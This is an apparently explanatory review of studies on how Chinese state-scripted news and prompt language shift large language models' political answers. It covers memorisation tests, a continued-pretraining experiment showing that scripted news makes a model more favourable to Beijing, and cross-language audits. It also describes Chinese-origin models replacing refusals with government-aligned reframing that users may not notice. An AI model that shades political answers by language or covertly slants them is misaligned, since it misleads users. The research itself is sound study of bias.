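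The state phrases were also rarer. The typical state opening appeared 89 times in the sample, and the typical control opening 3,469 times. Many of the control phrases are disclaimers, such as the news portal Sina's notice that publishing an article does not mean endorsing it. It is surprising that the models did no better on such common, predictable text. This may be because developers filter out disclaimers and other boilerplate before training, which would make the control phrases a weak benchmark. The models' ability to complete the state phrases at all is better evidence than the gap between their results on the state and control phrases.

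The threshold of 0.4 is lenient. One completion that counted as memorised matches the original only in the name of Xi's doctrine. With a threshold of 0.2, the memorisation rate for state phrases falls by about half but remains well above zero.

Party slogans appear in so many places that a model could learn to complete them exactly without seeing a scripted article. Waight and colleagues therefore also took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and gave the models the first half. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 Instruct ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one.

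Some of the fifty are weak evidence. In at least eight, the ending largely repeats the first half, so the model could succeed by copying the prompt. For example, a report on a rocket launch begins with a photo caption worded almost the same as the article. Others are telegrams of condolence, which follow a fixed form. But some are hard to explain unless the passage was in the model's training data. Claude 3 Opus exactly reproduced the end of a passage about keeping legal workers loyal to the party, the country, the people and the law. Newspapers and websites reprint such passages widely, so it could have learned this one from any copy.

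In *Memorization Evidence*, the same team repeats the *Nature* paper's phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Newer and larger models complete more of the phrases, and again do better on state phrases than on general web text. Part of the increase could come from changes in the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. It also searched the whole completion for the best match, while the original test checked only the beginning. The team rescored the old models the same way, but their completions were shorter and so had fewer chances to match.

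### Training a model on scripted news

The phrase tests make it very likely that commercial models were trained on Chinese state news, but they don't show whether it affected the models' answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese and so hardly any Chinese state news. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text.

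The team trained one copy of the model on scripted news and another on unscripted news from the same 46 state-controlled newspapers. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length so that both sets would cover broadly similar subjects. They trained the third copy on ordinary web documents from CulturaX, matched only by length. They had removed every web document with a similarity above 0.1 to any state-coordinated article, so this copy's training data contained almost none of the state's wording.

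To save computing power, the researchers kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a common method called LoRA. They trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave the original model and every saved version the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that they could answer questions.

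They then asked each version 828 political questions about six countries, 144 of them about China. The questions covered leaders, institutions and the political system, for instance whether the courts are fair or whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm. For each question, GPT-4o compared the new version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the country or leader. The new version's win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o chose its answer, and 50% means no difference.

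After the model was trained on the first 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate on Chinese-language questions about China was almost 80%. With only 144 questions, chance could move this figure six or seven percentage points up or down. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also pushed the win rate above 50%, but scripted news had the largest effect. Answers about other countries changed much less.

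A win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues print sample answers that give some idea of the size of the change. The table summarises the answers to "Is China an autocracy?", which they asked in Chinese after training on the full 64,000 examples.

| Additional training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
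| Scripted news | No. China's socialist system is a form of democracy, and China is a democratic country. |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. China is a socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government. |
| Ordinary Chinese web text | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. |

Training on scripted news thus reversed the answer, as did training on unscripted news, though with less praise. Single answers like these illustrate the effect without measuring it, and the results were less clear on other questions. Asked whether local elections in China are fair and just, all four versions answered yes, and the original model qualified this only with "to a certain extent". The version trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer, adding that candidates need the government's approval, which the original model had not mentioned. The version trained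 on ordinary web text wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

In the supplement's test of absolute favourability, GPT-4o judged each answer by itself instead of comparing two. Scripted news again raised favourability the most, so the result does not depend on the pairwise comparison.

### Effects in other languages

The researchers also used other languages to ask the version trained on scripted news the 144 questions about China. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It was next strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, and smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones.

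Waight and colleagues attribute this pattern to shared tokens. Traditional Chinese shares many characters with simplified Chinese, Japanese shares fewer, and Korean fewer still. Vietnamese borrowed much of its vocabulary from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet, so the small effect there suggests that the writing system matters more than the origin of the words. But the experiment did not directly vary the number of shared tokens, and languages with similar scripts also have other things in common, such as the topics their speakers write about.

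These results suggest that some of the content affects the answers given to users outside China. For example, a Japanese user could get a slightly more favourable answer about the Chinese government because of text that no Japanese outlet published.

### Does the result apply to commercial models?

The clearest causal evidence comes from comparing scripted and unscripted news. Both come from state-controlled newspapers, cover similar topics and date from the same years, so the scripts themselves seem to have an added effect. But the topics were matched fairly coarsely, in categories as broad as business and finance or local politics. If scripted articles mention leaders and institutions more often within those categories, they would have more influence on a model's answers about them, even if the tone were the same.

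Ordinary web text also raised favourability, which is harder to explain. Llama 2 knew little Chinese, so any Chinese text could have changed how it answers, and GPT-4o might have rated fuller or more fluent answers as more favourable. But better Chinese should also have affected answers about Germany or the United States, which changed much less. The web text itself may therefore lean towards the government, even without the state's exact wording. Its writers may favour the government, or censors may have removed critical pages. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

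For the same reason, the 80% figure overstates the effect of state scripting. Some of it comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and scripting accounts only for what scripted news adds to that. Training another copy on Chinese-language political news from outside the mainland government's control, such as articles from Taiwan, would help separate the two effects. If that copy became less favourable to Beijing, there would be stronger evidence that the slant of the text matters and not just its language.

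The experiment also used a far higher share of state-written news than is realistic. Every document in the scripted set was state-written, whereas only 1.64% of documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX contain state-coordinated wording. The scripted news also came last in training, which gave it more influence because each update can partly overwrite earlier ones. The researchers therefore describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

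The effect also depends on post-training. The main experiment used English instructions. When the team translated them into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the effect shrank for all three kinds of text, so the English instructions had made a large change in Chinese easier to find. Commercial developers post-train on far more than 6,706 examples, and in many languages, which may weaken the effect further.

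Using a model as judge is a smaller concern. GPT-4o may itself have learned from Chinese state news, but it was not told which training text had produced an answer, so a general bias should affect all three copies similarly. In their study of commercial models, Waight and colleagues used human ratings to correct the model judges' errors, and the results barely changed. They do not report the same correction for the training experiment.

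To check whether the result was specific to Llama 2, the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with eight billion parameters. Scripted news again made answers about China more favourable, and the effect again spread to other languages. Changing the number of additional parameters made little difference. However, both models are small by commercial standards, and nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can run the same test on those models' original training data.

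More broadly, Waight and colleagues reply that they probably underestimate the extent of state influence. Their reference sets contain only articles that they could trace to a script or to one app, and miss nearly all the indirect ways a government shapes what people write. This is a good reason to treat 1.64% as a low estimate, but it does not strengthen the training result. Scripted news is more tightly controlled than most state-influenced text, so an average state-influenced document would probably change a model less than a scripted one did. Waight and colleagues also note that the documents they trained on are less widespread than state-influenced text as a whole.

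They also argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together, including their tests of commercial models in different languages.

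## Do models give different political answers in different languages?

Nine recent commercial models all give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first found this gap in older models, which the companies have since retired, and then repeated the test on GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. They report the newer results on the *Model Audit* page of their project website.

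Each model answered the 828 questions from the training experiment in both languages. The researchers used Google Translate to put both answers into the same language. Six language models then each judged which answer reflected more positively on the country, leader or institution. The score is the average share of judges that preferred the answer to the Chinese question, so 0.5 means the language made no difference.

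DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59 on China, although it is the most favourable to China of the nine. Its English answers already praise the country's "whole-process people's democracy", so its Chinese answers can hardly be more favourable. A comparison between languages misses this kind of slant. For *Cross-Model Audit*, the team therefore also compared different models' answers in the same language. They combined all the comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating:

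$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of one model in one language, and "beats" means the judge finds its answer more favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength is about 40 times the average, so its answer would beat an average one about 98% of the time.

The new scores are not strictly comparable with the old ones because the team changed how it handles refusals. In the original test, the judge evaluated refusals along with other answers, and the refusals usually lost. The new test drops any question that the model refused in either language, which removes 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models mostly refuse the most sensitive questions, the scores for these two models are based on a less sensitive set of questions than the full test.

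### Human raters and real users' questions

The original tests are still useful because people judged some of the answers. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. If GPT-3.5 were more positive in Chinese whatever the subject, or if translation made its answers sound warmer, the second figure should also have been well above 50%.

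Language models acting as judges rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for the larger model from each company, so the models' weaker command of Chinese is unlikely to be the cause.

Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with rates between 53.5% and 77.8%. The results for the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern, although GPT-4o was somewhat more favourable to the United States in Chinese. This fits the idea that the models learned from Chinese text that is favourable to governments friendly with China.

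Researchers' questions may be more pointed than those people normally ask. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Because WildChat's users may not be typical, the team added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese.

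The researchers estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 asked it a question. Some of the slant may therefore end up in text that people present as their own.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In newer models, the gap widens as press freedom falls, closely matching the prediction. The project's *Cross-National Audit* compares answers in English with answers in the home languages of 37 language-exclusive countries, with China added for reference. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and how much the home language favours the government, so press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries.

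The original version used 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, and the same four older models. Waight and colleagues measured press freedom with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The six countries in the lowest category were India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. The six in the highest were Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania.

The less free a country's press was, the more all four models favoured that country in its own language relative to English. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the two languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the home language. Some of the correlation may therefore come from critical journalism in free countries rather than praise in countries with controlled media. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition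 between media outlets increases demand for negative news.

The pattern was also clear for questions about countries and institutions but weak for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians. The choice of leaders could also have weakened the result, because for most countries GPT-4o had named two leaders in power and two from the opposition, and a controlled press has no reason to praise the opposition.

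The 70% rule ensures that most speakers of a language live in the country, but not that most of the country's media use that language. For example, Afrikaans represents South Africa in the audit, although it is a minority language there. For such countries, the national press freedom score may be a poor indicator of what text in the language contains.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Language also affects models' answers about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten pairs of statements about the war in 112 languages. Each pair has a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement gives NATO's expansion much of the responsibility for the war, and the pro-Ukrainian one blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model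 rated its agreement with every statement ten times in each language, producing 67,200 scores in total.

For each language, Chupilkin calculates a balance:

$$B=\text{mean agreement with pro-Russian statements}-\text{mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements}$$

The balance runs from -100 to 100, and a negative value means the models agree more with the Ukrainian side. It was negative in all 112 languages, though its size varied.

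| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | -70.49 |
| Swedish | -53.87 |
| Russian | -44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | -42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | -27.31 |

Ukrainian and Russian are 25.52 points apart, mostly because Ukrainian is far from the average. When Chupilkin gave each country the average balance of its official languages, the mean across countries was -47.92. Russian is three points from this mean, while Ukrainian is almost 23 points away. If Russian state media strongly shaped the models' answers, Russian should be near the pro-Russian extreme, but Mandarin leans further that way. State-controlled outlets supply only about 0.9% of Russian pages in FineWeb-2, and the rest include pages written by exiles and Russian speakers in other countries, so the weak effect is perhaps unsurprising.

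Chupilkin then compared the countries' balances with three outside measures of their attitude to the war.

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with a more pro-Russian balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | -0.707 |

Many countries share official languages and therefore have the same balance. When Chupilkin averaged countries with identical sets of languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger. Removing any one pair of statements barely changed them. Chupilkin reports a 95% interval of 0.441 to 0.623 for the correlation with public opinion, but this treats the choice of countries as fixed. An ordinary interval for 35 countries would be about 0.29 to 0.76.

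A model's poor performance in a language could account for part of the pattern. Such a model may give all the statements similar scores, which brings the balance close to zero. Because the balance favours Ukraine in every language, this looks like a shift towards Russia. The Central African Republic has the most pro-Russian balance of any country, at -38.25. If this is the average for its two official languages, Sango and French, then French is at about -49, close to the mean, and the country's position is due to Sango alone, which has very little web text.

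Uncertainty can't explain everything, because Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia also have small languages and are among the most pro-Ukrainian countries. But a comparison that controlled for the amount of web text in each language would be more convincing, particularly for the UN votes, which include many poor countries with small languages.

Chupilkin suggests that both sides' information campaigns may have reached the training text, but does not trace any narrative to a corpus. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky compiled material that could help trace one in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*. To measure which side's account a model's output resembles, they paired neutral English statements about events in the war with Russian- and Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram channels.

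The language of a prompt can also affect how a model interprets a text it is given. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked a model to analyze the same Ukrainian civil society document with equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The two analyses differed considerably in rhetoric, ideological orientation and conclusions. The model had the whole text both times, so missing information about the document can't explain the differences. Because the experiment used only one document, it doesn't show how common such differences are.

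### Questions with a number as the answer

Numerical answers can be compared directly, without interpreting whether they are favourable. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 for the death tolls of individual airstrikes. They selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database, and asked about each one 50 times in each side's language.

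The model's death estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 percentage points). The model also denied the attack or described a different event more often in the attacker's language. For example, when asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it often brought up 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. Counting denials and descriptions of other events as zero deaths widens the gap to more than 50%.

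The two conflicts help rule out the number of speakers as the cause. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, and in both cases the estimates were higher in the language of the people under attack. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but GPT-4, the only newer model in the study, showed the same tendency in a small check with ten airstrikes from each conflict.

To check whether the model had learned inflated numbers from Arabic media, Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each Israeli airstrike. The death counts in these reports matched the database, which relies largely on international media, while the model's Arabic estimates were significantly higher. They conclude that the model couldn't match each airstrike to its death count and probably used numbers from deadlier, more widely reported attacks. The gap may therefore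 come from which attacks each language's media cover most, even if every report is accurate.

The Turkish part of the search suggests that coverage is missing. Only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes had a Turkish news report with a death count, although the search covered only outlets in one commercial database. A model with so little to learn from could easily deny an event or confuse it with another.

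Waight and colleagues also tested whether official text affects answers outside politics. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, without naming a country. The models were more likely to give a country's own official schedule if most speakers of its language lived there. Because the answers are numbers, no one has to judge their tone, and translation has little effect on them. But a model might also guess the user's country from the language and adapt its answer, which could be helpful with vaccines but more troubling with politics.

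### Where the differences are small

On other political questions, strong models can be very consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had eight models vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral.

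Mistral's result shows how weak command of a small language can look like a political opinion. It answered yes to 17% of the questions in German. In Romansh it refused 42% of the questions and answered yes to 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh yes share to about 48%. The consistency of the best models across languages doesn't contradict the results for China, because Swiss ballot questions are mostly domestic matters, and no government has filled the text in one language with its own account of them.

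General tests of ideology usually find some differences between languages, but the differences are hard to interpret. A popular test is the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used it in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every statement, and found significant variation between languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also tested 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. However, when the models played characters with different ideologies, the characters usually kept their relative positions in every language. The study therefore treats language as a factor in measurement and doesn't take the shifts as proof that models adapt their political reasoning to each culture.

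Small changes to the prompt can create or remove a difference between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between languages with neutral prompts, but did when it answered as a supporter of certain Argentine political movements. Mistral Large showed clear shifts only with neutral prompts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, the model's stance stayed the same across every variation of the prompt, which for some issues included a change of language.

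The effect of wording is largest in *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 models wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A small classifier learned to distinguish the passages for and against, then placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. The scale shows how close a model's supposedly neutral text is to its own arguments for either side.

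Language, mostly in combination with the topic, explained about 7.5% of the variation in the neutral passages, around five times as much as the choice of model did. But 88% of the variation was between passages with the same model, language and topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the prompts, since it remained when they removed randomness from the models' output. However, the prompts also differed in the type of text they asked for and the aspect of the topic they covered, so some of this variation reflects real differences between the tasks. Either way, one answer in each language is far too little evidence that a model answers differently across languages.

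No language had a consistent political lean across topics. Languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another. The differences also didn't match countries' cultural values any better than chance. These results fit poorly with the idea that each language's web gives a model a general ideology. The evidence that national webs affect models is much stronger for narrower subjects, particularly the country's own government.

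### Does the gap come from the training text?

In the audit of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues checked for translation effects by asking the same kinds of question about the United States and China in each language. A translation problem should have affected these answers too, but the correlation with press freedom largely disappeared, except that answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. The team also tested how well GPT-4o could translate 108 of the questions into each language and back, and excluded languages it handled poorly.

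The other large studies have less protection against translation effects. Amayuelas and colleagues translated 1,770 short phrases once and used them for all 11 models. The models showed similar differences between languages, which could mean that they learned from similar text or that the same slightly distorted phrases affected them all. Chupilkin also gave every model the same machine translations, and no independent translators confirmed that they were equivalent. Agreement between models therefore can't rule out a translation effect in either study.

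The judges are a less likely source of error in the audits by Waight and colleagues. Human raters found the gap on China without help from a model. For the 37 countries, replacing Claude with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers made little difference. The gap for the Claude models shrank somewhat when the judge read both answers in the home language instead of English, but the differences between free and less free countries remained.

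Models' weak command of small languages can't by itself produce the correlation with press freedom. Turkmen and Tajik are small languages of countries with little press freedom, but Estonian and Icelandic are small languages of much freer countries. Turkey and Vietnam also have little press freedom, but their languages have plenty of web text. The questions about the United States and China are again the best check, because poor command of a language should affect those answers too.

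The gap could also come from the English answers. Foreign critics of Turkmenistan's government wrote much of the English text about the country, so the English answers could be unusually harsh while the Turkmen ones are ordinary. Waight and colleagues repeated the audit on 30% of the questions with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, and the pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese is the stronger test because Chinese state media tends to defend authoritarian governments. If critical English text fully explained the gap, the pattern should have disappeared with Chinese for every model.

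These checks make it likely that the gap reflects something the models learned about each country in its own language. They don't rule out post-training or a live web search as a cause, or show why the text was favourable. People in a country with a controlled press may sincerely support their government, and their posts and articles would then push a model in the same direction as state media.

Chupilkin's results show how hard it is to distinguish sincere opinion from state direction. Most people writing in Ukrainian oppose the invasion without any instruction from their government, which alone could explain the extreme balance in Ukrainian. The correlation with public opinion fits sincere views at least as well as state campaigns. The two are also hard to separate in principle, because years of controlled news can change what people sincerely believe.

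None of the multilingual tests separates the two. The training experiment on scripted news comes closest, since the scripted articles changed a model more than other articles from the same newspapers did. For tests that don't involve training, the best option may be to compare nearly identical languages or scripts used in places with different media laws, such as simplified characters in mainland China and traditional ones in Taiwan. Chupilkin collected answers in both scripts but does not report how they compare.

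## Could later training or live web search explain the differences?

A model may answer more favourably in one language than in another because of its pretraining, because post-training taught it to, or because it searched the web and summarised what it found in that language. Search can't explain the older results. The version of GPT-3.5 that researchers tested had no web search, yet its answers about China were clearly more favourable in Chinese. Post-training is harder to rule out, because all commercial assistants go through it and their developers rarely publish the data.

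A developer could create a gap between languages by rewarding different views in each. This might be unintentional, if the people who rate Chinese answers see China differently from those who rate English ones. A gap could also appear because post-training works better in some languages than in others. Anthropic tries to train Claude to be politically even-handed and reports a score of 94% on its own test, according to Fortune (2026). If that training is less effective in Chinese, Claude's Chinese answers will stay closer to what it learned in pretraining. The slant would still come from the web text, and post-training would only determine which languages it appears in.

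### Does the lean exist before post-training?

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies both stages of training in open models that work mostly in English. The team chose Pythia 12B, Falcon 2 11B and OLMo 3 7B because their training corpora don't overlap. OLMo 3's developers also publish its post-training data. The team sampled documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents have nothing to do with politics.

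| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT-Mix | OLMo 3, post-training on sample conversations | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
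| DPO-Mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferences | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Post-training data contains less political text than pretraining data, but that text leans much further left. The true left-to-right ratios are probably higher than measured, because in a test on human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Its instructions also defined left and right in terms of American party politics, which would be a poor fit for many other countries.

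The lean depends on the topic and the method. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, an English web corpus used to train several of Google's earlier models. Texts about gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion leaned strongly progressive, while those on economic topics were fairly balanced. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who classified web domains instead of individual texts, found that FineWeb had slightly more content from the strong right than from the strong left.

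To find out whether models share the lean of their data, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For the data, they used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether documents support or oppose a policy, and calculated

$$S=\frac{\text{supporting}-\text{opposing}}{\text{supporting}+\text{opposing}}$$

Each model responded 30 times to each of 72 versions of 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. Before any post-training, OLMo 3's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in Dolma 3. After it was trained on sample conversations, its stances had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the conversations. The figure was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave so many unusable answers that its result was not statistically significant.

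OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction at every stage, so post-training didn't create its lean. However, the correlations don't show that each model learned its views from its own corpus. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. OLMo 3's answers would presumably match The Pile almost as well as they match Dolma 3.

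*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) tested causation directly by continuing the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of news and social media. The researchers measured the models' views with the Political Compass, whose scales run from -10 to 10. Social media text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and its economic score by 0.61. News moved the social score by 0.64 and the economic score by 0.90. Neither model had been post-trained as an assistant, so partisan text in pretraining is enough to shift a model's answers.

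None of these studies examined training data in other languages, but Ceron and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's political lean in one language also changed it in others. If this is generally true, post-training in English should narrow the gaps between languages, though it may not close them.

### Do models made in China answer differently?

Developers in China and elsewhere all train on Chinese web text, but only those in China are legally required to keep their models within the government's political limits. Comparing the two groups' models gives some idea of what developers add to the effect of the web text.

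In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and blocked pages of Chinese Wikipedia. They put each question to nearly every model 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for a foreign model was 2.8%.

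About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, meaning that they lacked the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

If Chinese web text were the main cause of the refusals, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor general ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models. This could be because it came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, or because it has academic origins.

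Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, reached a different result with writing tasks. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write texts, such as letters and report outlines, about 60 issues from American and Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had checked against human labels, classified each text's stance. The table shows the results for issues concerning China. "Supportive" and "critical" each combine two of the original categories.

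| Model | Supportive, English (%) | Supportive, Chinese (%) | Critical, English (%) | Critical, Chinese (%) | Refused, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 32.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 10.8 | 5.3 |

In English, the Chinese models were only slightly more supportive of China than the American ones. All four became more supportive in Chinese, and for GPT-4o mini the share of supportive texts almost tripled. Chinese regulation of AI developers can't explain that change in an American model.

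Lim and Röttger compared the two influences by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* are:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of texts with stance *i* in each distribution, and the result is zero when the shares are identical. Across all 60 issues, the average divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered more for most issues about China, while the developer's country mattered more for many issues about the United States.

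The two studies are compatible because they measured different behaviour. Pan and Xu mostly counted refusals to questions about dissidents and protests, while Lim and Röttger measured the stance of texts the models agreed to write. Whether a model refuses seems to depend mainly on who made it, but how favourably it writes depends at least as much on the language.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured both kinds of behaviour in nine open models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. A prompt in Chinese roughly tripled the odds that a model would present a subject in line with the Chinese government's account, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 14%. The increase was about the same for Chinese and foreign models, although the Chinese ones started from a higher level.

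This pattern would appear if all the models learned from similar Chinese text and Chinese developers added a further slant. But the developers could have added it through stricter selection of pretraining text as well as through post-training. Lim and Röttger acknowledge that comparing developers can't separate the two.

Comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese is another test. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. According to Yang and colleagues, the study compared answers in the two scripts and found signs of censorship even in Western models. A Western developer has little reason to train a model to give different political answers in each script, so a difference between them more likely comes from the web text used in pretraining.

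### What refusals and slanted answers reveal

Models mostly learn to refuse in post-training, since few web pages contain an AI assistant's apology for being unable to answer. A separate filter on the developer's website may also block an answer. In either case, the refusal reveals little about what the model learned from the web. In four models, Frank (*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, 2026) suppressed the internal signal that marks a question as politically sensitive in China. Three of them then gave accurate answers, so they had evidently learned the facts, while the fourth often named the wrong historical events.

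A slanted answer is harder to trace than a refusal, because the model may be repeating either the most common account in its pretraining text or an approved one it learned in post-training. Slanted answers can also replace refusals without the user noticing. Frank followed one model family over three generations and found that its refusal rate fell from 25% to zero while its answers moved closer to the Chinese government's account. Yang and colleagues found the same trend across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Someone who counted only refusals would therefore conclude that censorship had disappeared.

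The size of this shift is uncertain. Frank used a single language model as judge, and in a related test AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. Yang and colleagues used two judges, whose labels matched the majority of three human experts in 89.2% of the cases checked. However, the Qwen generations in that study also differ in size and architecture.

Testing too few questions can also mislead. Frank paired questions about China with similar ones about Western countries, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square with those at Kent State University. In a first test with eight questions, many of the 46 models seemed to treat the Chinese topics differently. With 32 questions, the difference remained only in a few Chinese models.

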